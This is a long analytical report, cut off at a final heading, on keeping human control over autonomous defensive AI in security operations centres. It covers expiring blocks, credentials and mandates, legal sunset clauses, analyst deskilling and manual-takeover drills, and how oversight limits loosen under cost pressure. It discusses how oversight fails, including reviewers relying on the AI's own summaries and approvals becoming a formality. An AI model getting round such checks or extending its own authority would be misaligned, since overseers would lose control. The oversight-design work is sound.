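| A credential | Access to the firewall lasts 30 minutes | The software can't give new orders until it gets a new credential | The blocks it has already imposed |
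| A mandate | Permission to isolate laptops without approval ends on 31 March | The software has to ask an analyst | Its ability to detect attacks and propose responses |

When an action such as a block expires, users get their access back, which limits the harm of a forgotten mistake but may also let an attacker back in. When a credential or mandate expires, existing blocks stay in place, but the response to the next attack is slower.

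### Blocks that lift themselves

Darktrace, a British security company, sells software that learns how each device on a network normally behaves and blocks unusual activity for a limited time. Darktrace's *Stopped in its tracks* describes a ransomware attack in which the software blocked a device's unusual connections for five minutes, starting one second after detection. The attackers had encrypted only four files by then. As more evidence arrived, the software imposed a longer and more severe restriction, quarantining the device for 24 hours.

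Staff can also set time limits themselves. Swimlane, which sells tools for automating security work, documents a command for manually starting a Darktrace action with a specified device, action type, duration and reason. Cisco's *Darktrace Network Clear Antigena Action* documents another command that ends an action early and reports an error if the request fails.

A time limit is most valuable when nobody is watching. In the earlier example, wrongly isolating the order server cost $250 a minute. An isolation that lasted from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday would cost $930,000, whereas one that expired after an hour would cost $15,000.

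Customers can also run Darktrace's software in Human Confirmation mode, in which a person must approve each action. Darktrace (2022) describes an attack on a customer that used this mode. At 6:36 one August morning, the software proposed blocking all outgoing connections from a device for an hour, but nobody approved the block. At 6:59 the device downloaded a program that recruits machines for denial-of-service attacks, and staff quarantined it by hand at 8:54.

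Darktrace claims that autonomous action would have prevented the attack entirely, but this is uncertain. It probably would have stopped the 6:59 download, but the block would have ended at 7:36, 78 minutes before the staff acted. The intruder had probably guessed the device's password and could have tried again, though the software might then have imposed another block. The customer's firewall seems to have limited the harm from the missing approval by stopping the malicious program from reaching its controllers.

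Darktrace's *When reality diverges from the playbook* (2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in January 2026, about three months after the intruders probably first got in. The defensive software initially blocked suspicious connections, but the attack continued once those blocks expired, and the software imposed new ones as it progressed. Darktrace says attacks commonly continue when time-limited measures expire or staff can't respond quickly enough.

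These accounts all come from the vendor. No independent party seems to have measured how often attacks outlast the blocks, or how often expiry ends a mistaken block.

### Renewing a block on fresh evidence

Suppose a one-hour block on the order server is about to end and no analyst has looked at the case. If the alarm was false, extending the block for another hour costs $15,000. If the attack is real, letting the block lapse costs $5,000 for each minute until the software blocks the server again. Extending is then cheaper if:

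> Chance that the attack is real > 3 ÷ (3 + minutes needed to block it again)

If the software would need one minute to recognise a resumed attack, it should extend the block when the chance of the attack resuming is above 75%. If it would need ten minutes, that threshold falls to 23%. A short block is therefore much safer when the software can recognise a resumed attack quickly.

The software needs fresh evidence to estimate that chance, but a block can suppress the evidence. An intruder who can't reach the server can't do anything suspicious on it, so an hour without alerts doesn't show that the server is clean. Before the block ends, the software should look for the attacker's program and for outgoing connections from the server that the block refused. In the August case, the infected device kept trying to reach its controllers after staff quarantined it. A patient intruder might make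 no such attempts, so an analyst should also examine any server that handles customers' orders.

Limiting how often the software can renew its own block also makes sense, because a faulty detector that keeps flagging the same harmless program could otherwise turn a one-hour block into a permanent one. The company could allow three automatic extensions and then require a person to decide. If nobody answers, the software would default to partial containment, which is less disruptive.

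### Credentials that last for one task

Software that holds a permanent password for the firewall can misuse it at any time, and so can a thief who copies it. A separate server can instead issue a credential that works on one firewall for 30 minutes. If a thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for another 15 minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a credential that lasts 90 days. A short lifetime gives little protection if the intruder controls the defensive software itself and can request another credential. The issuing server should therefore check that each request matches an open incident.

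Expiring credentials give staff a second way to stop the software. If the off switch fails, they can stop the server from issuing new ones, and the software loses access within 30 minutes. At the cap of ten isolations a minute described earlier, it could still isolate up to 300 devices in that time, so this works better as a backup than as the main control.

A credential that expires too soon can leave a mistake in place. Suppose the software isolates a laptop for an hour using a 30-minute credential. After 30 minutes, the software can't release the laptop if the alarm turns out to be false. If the software also runs the timer, it can't end the isolation when the hour is up. The timer should run on the firewall or the laptop, where it doesn't depend on the software's access. An intruder who disables the server that issues credentials can also leave the company without automated defence, so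 that server needs a backup.

### A date for the whole mandate

No published proposal seems to put a sunset clause on an organisation's permission for software to defend it autonomously, and no organisation seems to have reported trying this. Yazdinejad and colleagues would make each action expire unless a person renews it, but the software would keep its permission to take new actions. Dykstra comes closer with "temporal maintenance", which requires people to keep their understanding of a system up to date as it changes.

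Darktrace's software already lets customers restrict autonomous action to certain hours, so a company could return decisions to its analysts every morning. But the software would regain its authority every evening without anyone asking whether it should. Darktrace also reports that many customers start in Human Confirmation mode and switch to full autonomy "within weeks". A customer that switches without setting an end date has no scheduled occasion to reconsider.

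If a mandate expired only on a fixed date, reviewers would miss changes between reviews. In Prinos and Brush's experiment, Microsoft's automation behaved very differently in two baseline attacks run two days apart. A mandate could therefore end on a fixed date or when the vendor changes what the software may do, whichever comes first. Ending it after every small update would create too many renewals for reviewers to handle.

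### The US law on sharing threat information

Legislatures used sunset clauses long before companies used defensive AI, so these laws are precedents but not tests of the technology. The closest precedent is the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which authorises companies to monitor their networks and take defensive measures, and protects them from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the government's sharing programme sends signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, directly to participants' security equipment.

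Congress gave the act a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Tony Monell, a former US defence official, had predicted that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight", according to Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* (2025). About a month into the lapse, a senior official at the US cyber-security agency said sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). He wanted the act renewed for ten years, so he had little reason to play down the damage, but he also credited his agency with keeping sharing steady.

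A year after the expiry, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quoted a similar assessment from Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information. He had not seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. Nobody appears to have published a count of the warnings companies withheld or the attacks that followed, and companies that never started sharing would be especially hard to count.

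The first lapse may have done little harm partly because people expected it to end. It lasted six weeks. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that after a second lapse of a few days, Congress renewed the act retroactively to its original expiry. The government had also said it would keep the sharing platform running, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). This is weak evidence about a permanent lapse, and weaker still about software that must stop acting when its authority expires, because companies could keep sharing without legal protection if they accepted the risk.

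Congress has since extended the act by months at a time.

| Period | Status of the act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| To 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed, then renewed retroactively |
| To 30 September 2026 | In force |
| To 11 December 2026 | In force under a temporary funding law |

Industry groups want Congress to renew the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 3 December 2026, the Senate majority leader began the process for a vote on another funding bill, but negotiators had not yet released its text (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

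These renewals have involved little reassessment of the act. The February renewal changed only the expiration date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026), even though the act's definitions don't specifically cover AI or industrial equipment. Roll Call attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants a provision that would stop the government from pressuring social media companies. That provision has little to do with how well companies share threat information. The House passed the latest extension 370 to 48, but as part of a bill to keep the government open, so the vote is weak evidence of members' views of the act.

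The repeated deadlines also make planning harder. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that companies can't plan long-term sharing when they don't know whether the protections will last. A SOC would have the same difficulty if its mandate came up for renewal every few weeks, because it couldn't decide how many analysts to hire for the night shift.

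### What outlasts an expired authority

In April 2021, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed web shells from hundreds of American computers with a court's permission. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder control a server remotely. Attackers had installed them through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system, and some owners had not removed them. The FBI sent commands through each web shell to copy it and then delete it from the server.

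The operation covered only the remaining web shells of one hacking group, and federal rules give investigators at most 14 days to carry out such a warrant. The FBI didn't repair the flaws in Exchange or search for other malicious programs the intruders might have installed, so owners still had to do both. When the warrant ended, unrepaired servers were still open to new attacks, and the FBI would have needed new permission to act again.

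The time limit prevented the FBI from deleting anything further under that warrant, but the owners could not undo the deletions already made. Those deletions probably did little harm because the FBI targeted files that attackers had planted. If a defensive AI had two weeks' authority to delete files, the expiry of that authority would not restore a file it had wrongly deleted on the first day.

An authority can also expire while the activity it permitted continues. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allowed US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, expired in June 2026. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) relays reports that existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection.

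The same thing would happen in a SOC if the mandate ended on 31 March but the software's credentials worked until June. An auditor reading the policy would think analysts were approving every isolation, while the software kept acting without approval. The credentials for autonomous action should therefore expire no later than the mandate, and staff should test on 1 April that the firewall refuses an unapproved order.

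### Whether renewal becomes routine

US national emergencies are a well-known example of routine renewal. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice to Congress and the public. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, counted 58 emergencies declared under the act by early February 2019, of which 31 were still in effect. The 1979 emergency over Iran was still in force in 2025, after more than 40 annual renewals.

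The other 27 had ended, so renewal wasn't automatic. Many emergencies also support sanctions that a president may have good reason to continue. But the president both uses the powers and decides whether to keep them. To end an emergency, Congress has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, as happened twice in 2019 with the emergency at the Mexican border.

Counter-terrorism law has a more mixed record. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 permanent and gave the other two a new end date. Those two lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress restored them with a ban on collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. They lapsed again in March 2020.

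The 2015 change came two years after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the bulk collection. The deadline forced Congress to act, but his disclosures had given it a specific reason to change the law. When Congress extended the same power in 2011, many members didn't know the government was using it to collect phone records in bulk. A sunset clause seems more likely to lead to a real decision when the people deciding have new information about how the authority has worked.

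A high renewal rate doesn't show that nobody is deciding. In the earlier worked example, requiring approval for laptops would cost $182,000 a month more than letting the software act alone, so a careful manager would renew that mandate every time. For the order server, requiring approval would save $70,000 a month, so she should let the mandate lapse. Each class of machine needs its own renewal decision, because if one mandate covers both, she may renew it for the savings on laptops and leave the software acting alone on the order server too.

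### Making the renewal a decision

The mandate could end unless somebody shows that the software has met a stated standard. The reviewer could count the attacks the software stopped and the wrong isolations staff reversed, but with two attacks a month, a quarterly review covers only six. Software that misses three attacks in ten would still stop all six about 12% of the time. If the company adds 20 simulated attacks, the chance of a perfect record falls to about one in 10,000. Simulated attacks take staff time and may resemble real ones poorly, but they would give the reviewer much more evidence than six successes.

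Another remedy is to require a second manager to approve the renewal. The SOC's manager saves analysts' time by keeping the software autonomous, while the manager responsible for customers' orders deals with the disruption when it wrongly isolates a system. Requiring both to agree brings both the time saved and the disruption into the decision. It also gives each manager a veto, which they may use to bargain over something else, as Paul has done with the information-sharing act.

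A different approver isn't necessarily an independent one. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this for any two roles in security work, one that makes errors and one that checks for them:

> Coincident-failure ratio = checker's miss rate on the first role's own errors ÷ checker's miss rate on errors planted independently

A ratio of 1 means that the software and the reviewer fail independently. Suppose 2% of the software's actions are wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of errors that outside testers plant. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of all actions are errors that she misses. If she instead misses 30% of the software's own errors, the ratio is 3 and the share rises to 0.6%.

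This could easily happen if the reviewer relies on a summary written by the same language model that made the decisions. Ghanem cites research in which models favoured their own output when judging it, and other research in which more capable models made mistakes that were more alike. Buying the summary tool from another vendor may not help, because the two vendors' models may have learned from much the same data. It would be safer for her to read a random sample of cases from the firewall's records before seeing any summary.

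Neither remedy can do much more than improve the terms of renewal if nobody can contain an attack by hand. The company will then renew the AI's authority even when the evidence against doing so is damning, and an independent reviewer will approve the renewal for the same reason. So the company also needs a fallback that staff have rehearsed and keep usable. This is the most expensive of the three remedies because the company has to pay for people it may rarely use, and managers under commercial pressure to renew may cut those jobs first.

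The company could make lapses routine by letting the mandate for one department end for a week each quarter, on a date it keeps secret from outsiders. During that week, analysts would have to approve any isolation in that department, while the software kept defending the rest of the network without approval. If the company chose the department at random, it could also roughly compare how the same software performs with and without an approval step. One department may see no attack in a week, so the company would need many quarters of data, or results pooled with other companies, to get useful figures.

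A mandate should expire when a full shift is available to take over, such as on a Tuesday morning. If it expires at midnight on a Saturday, refusing to renew it looks reckless. During an attack, the manager on duty could extend the mandate once, for 24 hours, and record why. A second extension should need someone else's agreement, or the emergency exception will become the usual way to renew.

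## Practising defence without the machine

If a company lets the software's mandate lapse, its analysts have to be able to take over immediately. Analysts who haven't contained an attack by hand for two years may struggle to do so, even if every off switch works.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation erodes operators' skills in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore lose the frequent, easy cases that kept them in practice, but they must still take over on the rare occasions when the automation fails. Something is probably wrong with the plant at those times too, so the work requires more skill than usual from operators whose skills have declined over months of watching a screen.

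Better automation makes this problem worse because people have to take over less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. A SOC that automated containment in 2025 may still employ analysts who used to do it by hand, but the people it hires in 2030 may never have done it.

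Even a skilled operator needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An analyst who takes over during an attack doesn't have that time. If an infection doubles every five minutes, it grows eightfold during a 15-minute briefing.

Bainbridge wrote about factories and cockpits and reported no experiment of her own. The best measurements of skill loss come from studies of airline pilots and doctors, which are precedents for defensive AI but don't test it.

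### What airline pilots forgot

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. Their hand-flying skills were still mostly intact. When flying by hand towards the airport, they did not make significantly more errors in course, speed or altitude than with the autopilot on.

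The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flying. Without the computer that tracks the route, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older navigation radio, but they made the serious errors when they didn't check where they were and what they had to do next.

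Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Who checked other instruments | Who diagnosed it | Who strayed from altitude or heading, or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

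Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but about a third didn't compare the faulty altimeter or heading display with a working one. An analyst could make the same mistake if she saw a server renaming thousands of files and isolated it without checking whether someone had scheduled a migration. Clicking "isolate" is the easy part, as moving the controls is for a pilot, so a drill that only tests whether she can find the button will miss the skill she is most likely to have lost, which is checking what is actually wrong.

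The experiment didn't test the same pilots earlier, so it can't show how much they had forgotten. Three of the 16 didn't report ever having had considerable training with puzzling instruments. Pilots who said they practised such problems in their regular training did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. A SOC that repeats one ransomware scenario every year may also gain little from the practice.

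Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. Mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. This suggests that pilots who actively follow the automation may keep their skills better, though a correlation among 16 people can't establish that.

How often people need to practise probably depends on the skill. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations. If analysts forget at a similar rate, one drill a year is not enough.

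### What happened when clinics introduced AI

The most cited evidence that AI itself causes skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen and used it only on some days. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after.

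Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4% of unaided examinations, down from 28.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains. She also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect how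 much they found.

The study's findings call for caution because doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they started using it. That difference could be due to chance, but in a randomised trial the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors had become worse even with the AI's help, or something else, such as a different mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without the AI.

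Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging 27.6 years' experience to forget how to find a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have become less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. If so, an announced drill could miss the problem, because participants would be paying attention that day.

A later trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

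| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. These doctors also found no more with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it less than the Polish doctors did. The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but the improvement didn't last. This suggests that working with a capable machine doesn't train junior staff to work alone.

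*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical research, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, includes the later trial and calls the results inconsistent.

### Studies of security analysts

No published study seems to have compared how well SOC analysts work unaided before and after their employer introduced AI. Consultancies have predicted that analysts will lose their skills, but these predictions can't replace such a study.

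The longest study of language model use in a working SOC followed 45 analysts at one organisation for ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), they sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, 31% of which were about understanding commands. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) adds that analysts used the model mainly to interpret data and didn't treat it as a decision authority. An analyst who asks what a command does and then decides for herself still gets practice at deciding, so the study provides little evidence about software that acts on its own to contain attacks.

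Relying too much on AI was a central concern in interviews with 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), though the interviews recorded opinions and didn't measure skill. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked as analysts inside a SOC while they built and introduced an AI assistant there. That arrangement would suit a study of skill loss. Researchers could test how well analysts solve old cases unaided before the assistant arrives, then repeat the test with comparable cases six months later. They would also need a SOC without the assistant for comparison, because analysts' skills may change for other reasons.

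*It is Not Yet Another Tool* also cites research on 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or introduced errors. An analyst who has only worked from such summaries may not know which details to look for in the original logs.

### Designing a drill

Before a drill, the company has to decide how much to switch off. It could switch off automatic containment but leave the AI's detection running, switch off the AI but keep ordinary alert rules, or do without computers altogether. The first option is the easiest, but it doesn't test whether analysts would notice an attack that the AI missed.

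Suppose the company chooses the second version and runs the drill on a copy of one department's network:

1. A manager orders the analysts to stop the AI without telling them which of the off switches still works.
2. Testers start a ransomware attack while an approved migration is renaming files on another server.
3. The analysts investigate with ordinary logs and alerts. They may not use an AI assistant or the AI's earlier summaries.
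4. They contain the attack, reverse any wrong isolations and restore the order server from a backup.
5. Referees record the times and what evidence the analysts checked before each decision.

The pass marks in this table are only illustrations.

| Task | Clock starts | Clock stops | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The manager gives the order | The firewall refuses a test command from the AI | 5 minutes |
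| Detect | The testers take their first hostile action | An analyst identifies an affected machine | 30 minutes |
| Contain | The analyst identifies the machine | The testers can't reach any other machine | 15 minutes |
| Restore | The manager approves recovery | An employee completes a test order | 4 hours |

Many teams would fail at first. In Cyberbit's simulated attacks, the median team took 62 minutes to detect the attack and another 71 minutes to begin responding.

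Speed alone would be a poor test, because an analyst who isolates every machine will contain the attack quickly. Ghanem recommends regularly measuring the share of planted faults that reviewers catch unaided and how long they take to halt the system. The company could plant 20 faults in the drill, including both attacks and healthy machines that the AI seems to have isolated by mistake. It should also include harmless events that look suspicious and count how many the analysts wrongly act on.

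Planting more faults makes the result more reliable. With five faults and a pass mark of four, a team that normally catches 80% of faults would fail about a quarter of the time, and a team that catches only half would pass almost a fifth of the time. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 14, the better team would pass 91% of the time and the weaker one 6%.

Detecting a gradual decline takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 70%, the company would need about 290 faults before the fall and 290 after it. It could collect these easily by having each analyst solve one closed case unaided at the start of every shift, before seeing the AI's verdict. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators of industrial plants might take manual control for a short time in each shift. Six analysts each working 230 shifts a year would produce 1,380 results, or 290 in about two and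 a half months. The practice doesn't weaken the defence, because the AI has already dealt with these attacks. But most closed cases are easy, so the company would still need drills for the hard ones.

Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Varying the drill scenario helps, and so does having someone outside the SOC write it.

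### What should follow a failed drill

Kang and colleagues require staff to rehearse undoing reversible or high-impact actions before software may take them on its own. If the rehearsal fails, or if recovery takes longer than permitted, the software loses that authority until it passes a new test. In the example drill, the AI would lose its authority to isolate order servers if the analysts couldn't bring one back within four hours.

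The rule makes sense for rollback because an action that nobody can undo in time isn't really reversible. Applying it when analysts fail to detect attacks would be dangerous, because suspending the AI would leave the defence to people who had just shown they couldn't detect them.

The company should act on a failed detection test. It could refuse to give the AI any new powers, retrain the analysts and repeat the test within a month, and pay another firm to keep qualified people on call in the meantime. If the team fails again, the managers who decide whether to renew the AI's mandate should know that they currently have no real alternative to renewing it.

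Ghanem argues that a person who lacks the competence, information or time to review an action shouldn't count as oversight. So if an analyst fails the test, the company should also stop relying on her approval as a safeguard for the order server and send those approval requests to somebody who has passed.

### Working by hand in practice

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually in suitable conditions, after its analysis found an increase in handling errors. Since March 2019, it has also required airline pilots to train in simulators for events such as losing reliable airspeed readings, the fault that took 15 of the 16 pilots close to a stall in the 747 simulator. The simulator training comes closer to exercising the skills that had weakened most, because pilots have to do more than keep the aircraft steady when an instrument is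 wrong.

Electricity companies rehearse restarting the grid after a blackout. North American reliability rules require regional coordinators to hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year. In 2018, DARPA and the US Department of Energy had power engineers restart an isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while testers attacked it. These exercises are a precedent for rehearsing the restoration of a company's systems, but they do not test defensive AI.

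Two attacks show what manual work can achieve, although neither victim lost a defensive AI. On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms couldn't restore power remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The companies kept operating some equipment manually for months.

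This worked because the switches had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. In a SOC, the equivalent would be a firewall that analysts can still reach and change without the AI or its management server. A company can check this in a few minutes, but the check only helps if it is done before an attack.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network to ransomware on 19 March 2019. It refused to pay, and many plants switched to manual operation and paper orders. The BBC reported that long-retired workers returned to some plants to help colleagues run them the old way. A week later, most of the business that makes shaped aluminium parts was producing 70% to 80% of normal output, but its unit that makes parts for buildings had almost stopped. Norsk Hydro estimated that it lost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner (roughly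 $40 million) in the first week.

Manual work thus kept much of the company running, but at a high price. It also depended partly on people who had learned the job before automation, and Bainbridge thought the supply of such people would run out.

In October 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to plan how they would keep operating without their computers and then rebuild them. It said the plans should be kept on paper or offline and should include how staff would communicate without work email. In 2022, the US cyber-security agency CISA advised operators of industrial equipment to test their manual controls in case the network became unavailable or untrustworthy. Such plans help a company survive after its defence has failed, but they don't keep analysts in practice at stopping the attack.

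### What a drill costs

If six analysts spend an eight-hour day on the drill and two organisers spend three days each preparing it, the drill would take 96 hours and cost $7,200 at an assumed $75 an hour. Four drills a year would cost $28,800. The daily practice on closed cases would cost about $34,500 a year if each case took 20 minutes.

Switching off the live defence for a drill creates the risk that a real attack will arrive while it is off. If two attacks a month come at random times, the chance of one beginning during an eight-hour drill is about 2.2%. If the analysts took 133 minutes to respond, as Cyberbit's median times suggest, an attack costing $5,000 a minute would do $665,000 of damage.

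| Where the AI is off | Staff time | Average extra damage from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, at a random time | $7,200 | $14,600 |
| Whole network, in office hours | $7,200 | $5,900 |
| One department with a tenth of the network, in office hours | $7,200 | $590 |
| A replica | $7,200, plus the cost of the replica | None, if other staff watch the real network |

The second row uses Sophos' finding that attackers launch only 12% of ransomware in office hours, which make up about 30% of the week. A drill held only in office hours doesn't test the people who work nights and weekends, when the company is most likely to need them, and the replica is the safest place to test those shifts.

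A company that couldn't survive a worst-case loss of $665,000 shouldn't switch off its whole defence for practice, even if the average cost is small. Whoever runs the drill needs a way to end it immediately and restore the AI if a real attack begins, and analysts need to know how to report an event that isn't part of the exercise.

Drills on a replica are less realistic because the replica may lack recent changes to the real network, and isolating the wrong server there loses no money. A company could run most drills on a replica and switch off the AI in one real department once a year. The week in which a department's mandate lapses wouldn't replace this drill if the AI still proposed each isolation, because the analysts would practise approving its findings instead of making their own.

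### When attacks exceed what people can handle

People couldn't take over some of the AI's work, however well trained they are. The study of SOC workloads that Prinos and Brush cite recorded at least 24,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day. Ordinary filtering rules could remove many of the alerts, but people couldn't read every one as the software does.

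Speed imposes a similar limit. Suppose four analysts can each isolate one device every three minutes, and an infection doubles every five minutes. They can keep up only while fewer than ten devices are infected, or for about the first 16 minutes of the attack. Training them to work twice as fast would give them five more minutes, but the median team in Cyberbit's exercises took an hour to detect an attack.

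Drills can still teach analysts to use the time they have. Bainbridge suggested that a few manual responses, practised until they become automatic, might give operators more time in an emergency. In a SOC, one such response might be disconnecting an entire office in a single step. This cuts off hundreds of healthy machines, but it contains an attack that analysts could not stop one laptop at a time. Staff can also practise keeping a minimum service going, for example by cutting the order server off from every other internal machine and taking urgent orders by telephone.

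Bainbridge thought failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Most companies have already built their networks, but they can keep a second automatic defence with simple fixed rules that doesn't depend on the AI, and use drills to teach analysts when to switch to it. An analyst can make that one decision under pressure, even when she could never make the thousands that follow.

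## Whether the limits last under pressure to remove them

A company can limit its defensive AI carefully, drill its analysts and still lose human control within a few years, without anyone deciding to give it up. Managers see the slower responses and night-shift wages that come with a limit every week, but they see its benefit only when the software goes badly wrong. If the delegation argument is right, competition adds to the pressure to remove the limits.

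### How limits loosen

Engineers can loosen an AI's limits simply because it has performed well. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?*, a report from the RSAC security conference in March 2026, quotes Randall Degges of Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, on how engineers decide when to stop reviewing an AI's decisions. They log each decision and have a human reviewer judge whether she would have made the same one. As the rate of agreement approaches 100%, they become confident enough to remove the reviewer from the process.

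When software is tested before it is trusted, a single agreement rate can hide errors in the decisions that matter most. Suppose 1,980 of 2,000 logged decisions concern laptops and 20 concern servers. If the AI is right about every laptop and wrong about half the servers, it still scores 99.5%. Scoring servers separately would reveal the problem, but 20 cases are too few to show that the software is reliable on servers. Even if it made no mistakes on those 20, its true error rate on servers could plausibly be as high as 14%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 server decisions without a mistake.

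The score also depends on people continuing to review. Once they stop, nobody records disagreements, so the company has no evidence for narrowing the envelope again unless it keeps auditing a sample.

Exceptions tend to become permanent because someone has to decide to remove them. Suppose a company lets its software isolate production servers without approval during a ransomware attack one weekend. A manager who withdraws the permission on Monday risks blame if the next attack gets through, but nobody will blame her for leaving it in place. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance from Australia's cyber-security centre and its partners in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives an invented example from purchasing. A company gives an AI agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to reduce friction, and checks the permissions only when it installs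 the agent. Other agents come to rely on this one. An intruder who compromises a minor tool then gains all of the agent's access and can approve payments, while the logs look normal.

Approval can become a formality while the written policy stays the same. The Australian centre's companion guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), lists overreliance, oversight fatigue and cost pressure among the risks of using AI. If an analyst approves every request within seconds, her approval no longer protects anything, and her manager has a good argument for automating it. The manager could instead send her fewer requests so that she has time to check them.

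A company can lose its manual staff just as gradually. Keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. If a team of six loses two analysts, and the company doesn't replace them because the software is working well, somebody has to be on call from home for part of the week. Approvals then take longer, which makes the case for automatic action look stronger.

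### Whether organisations really do this

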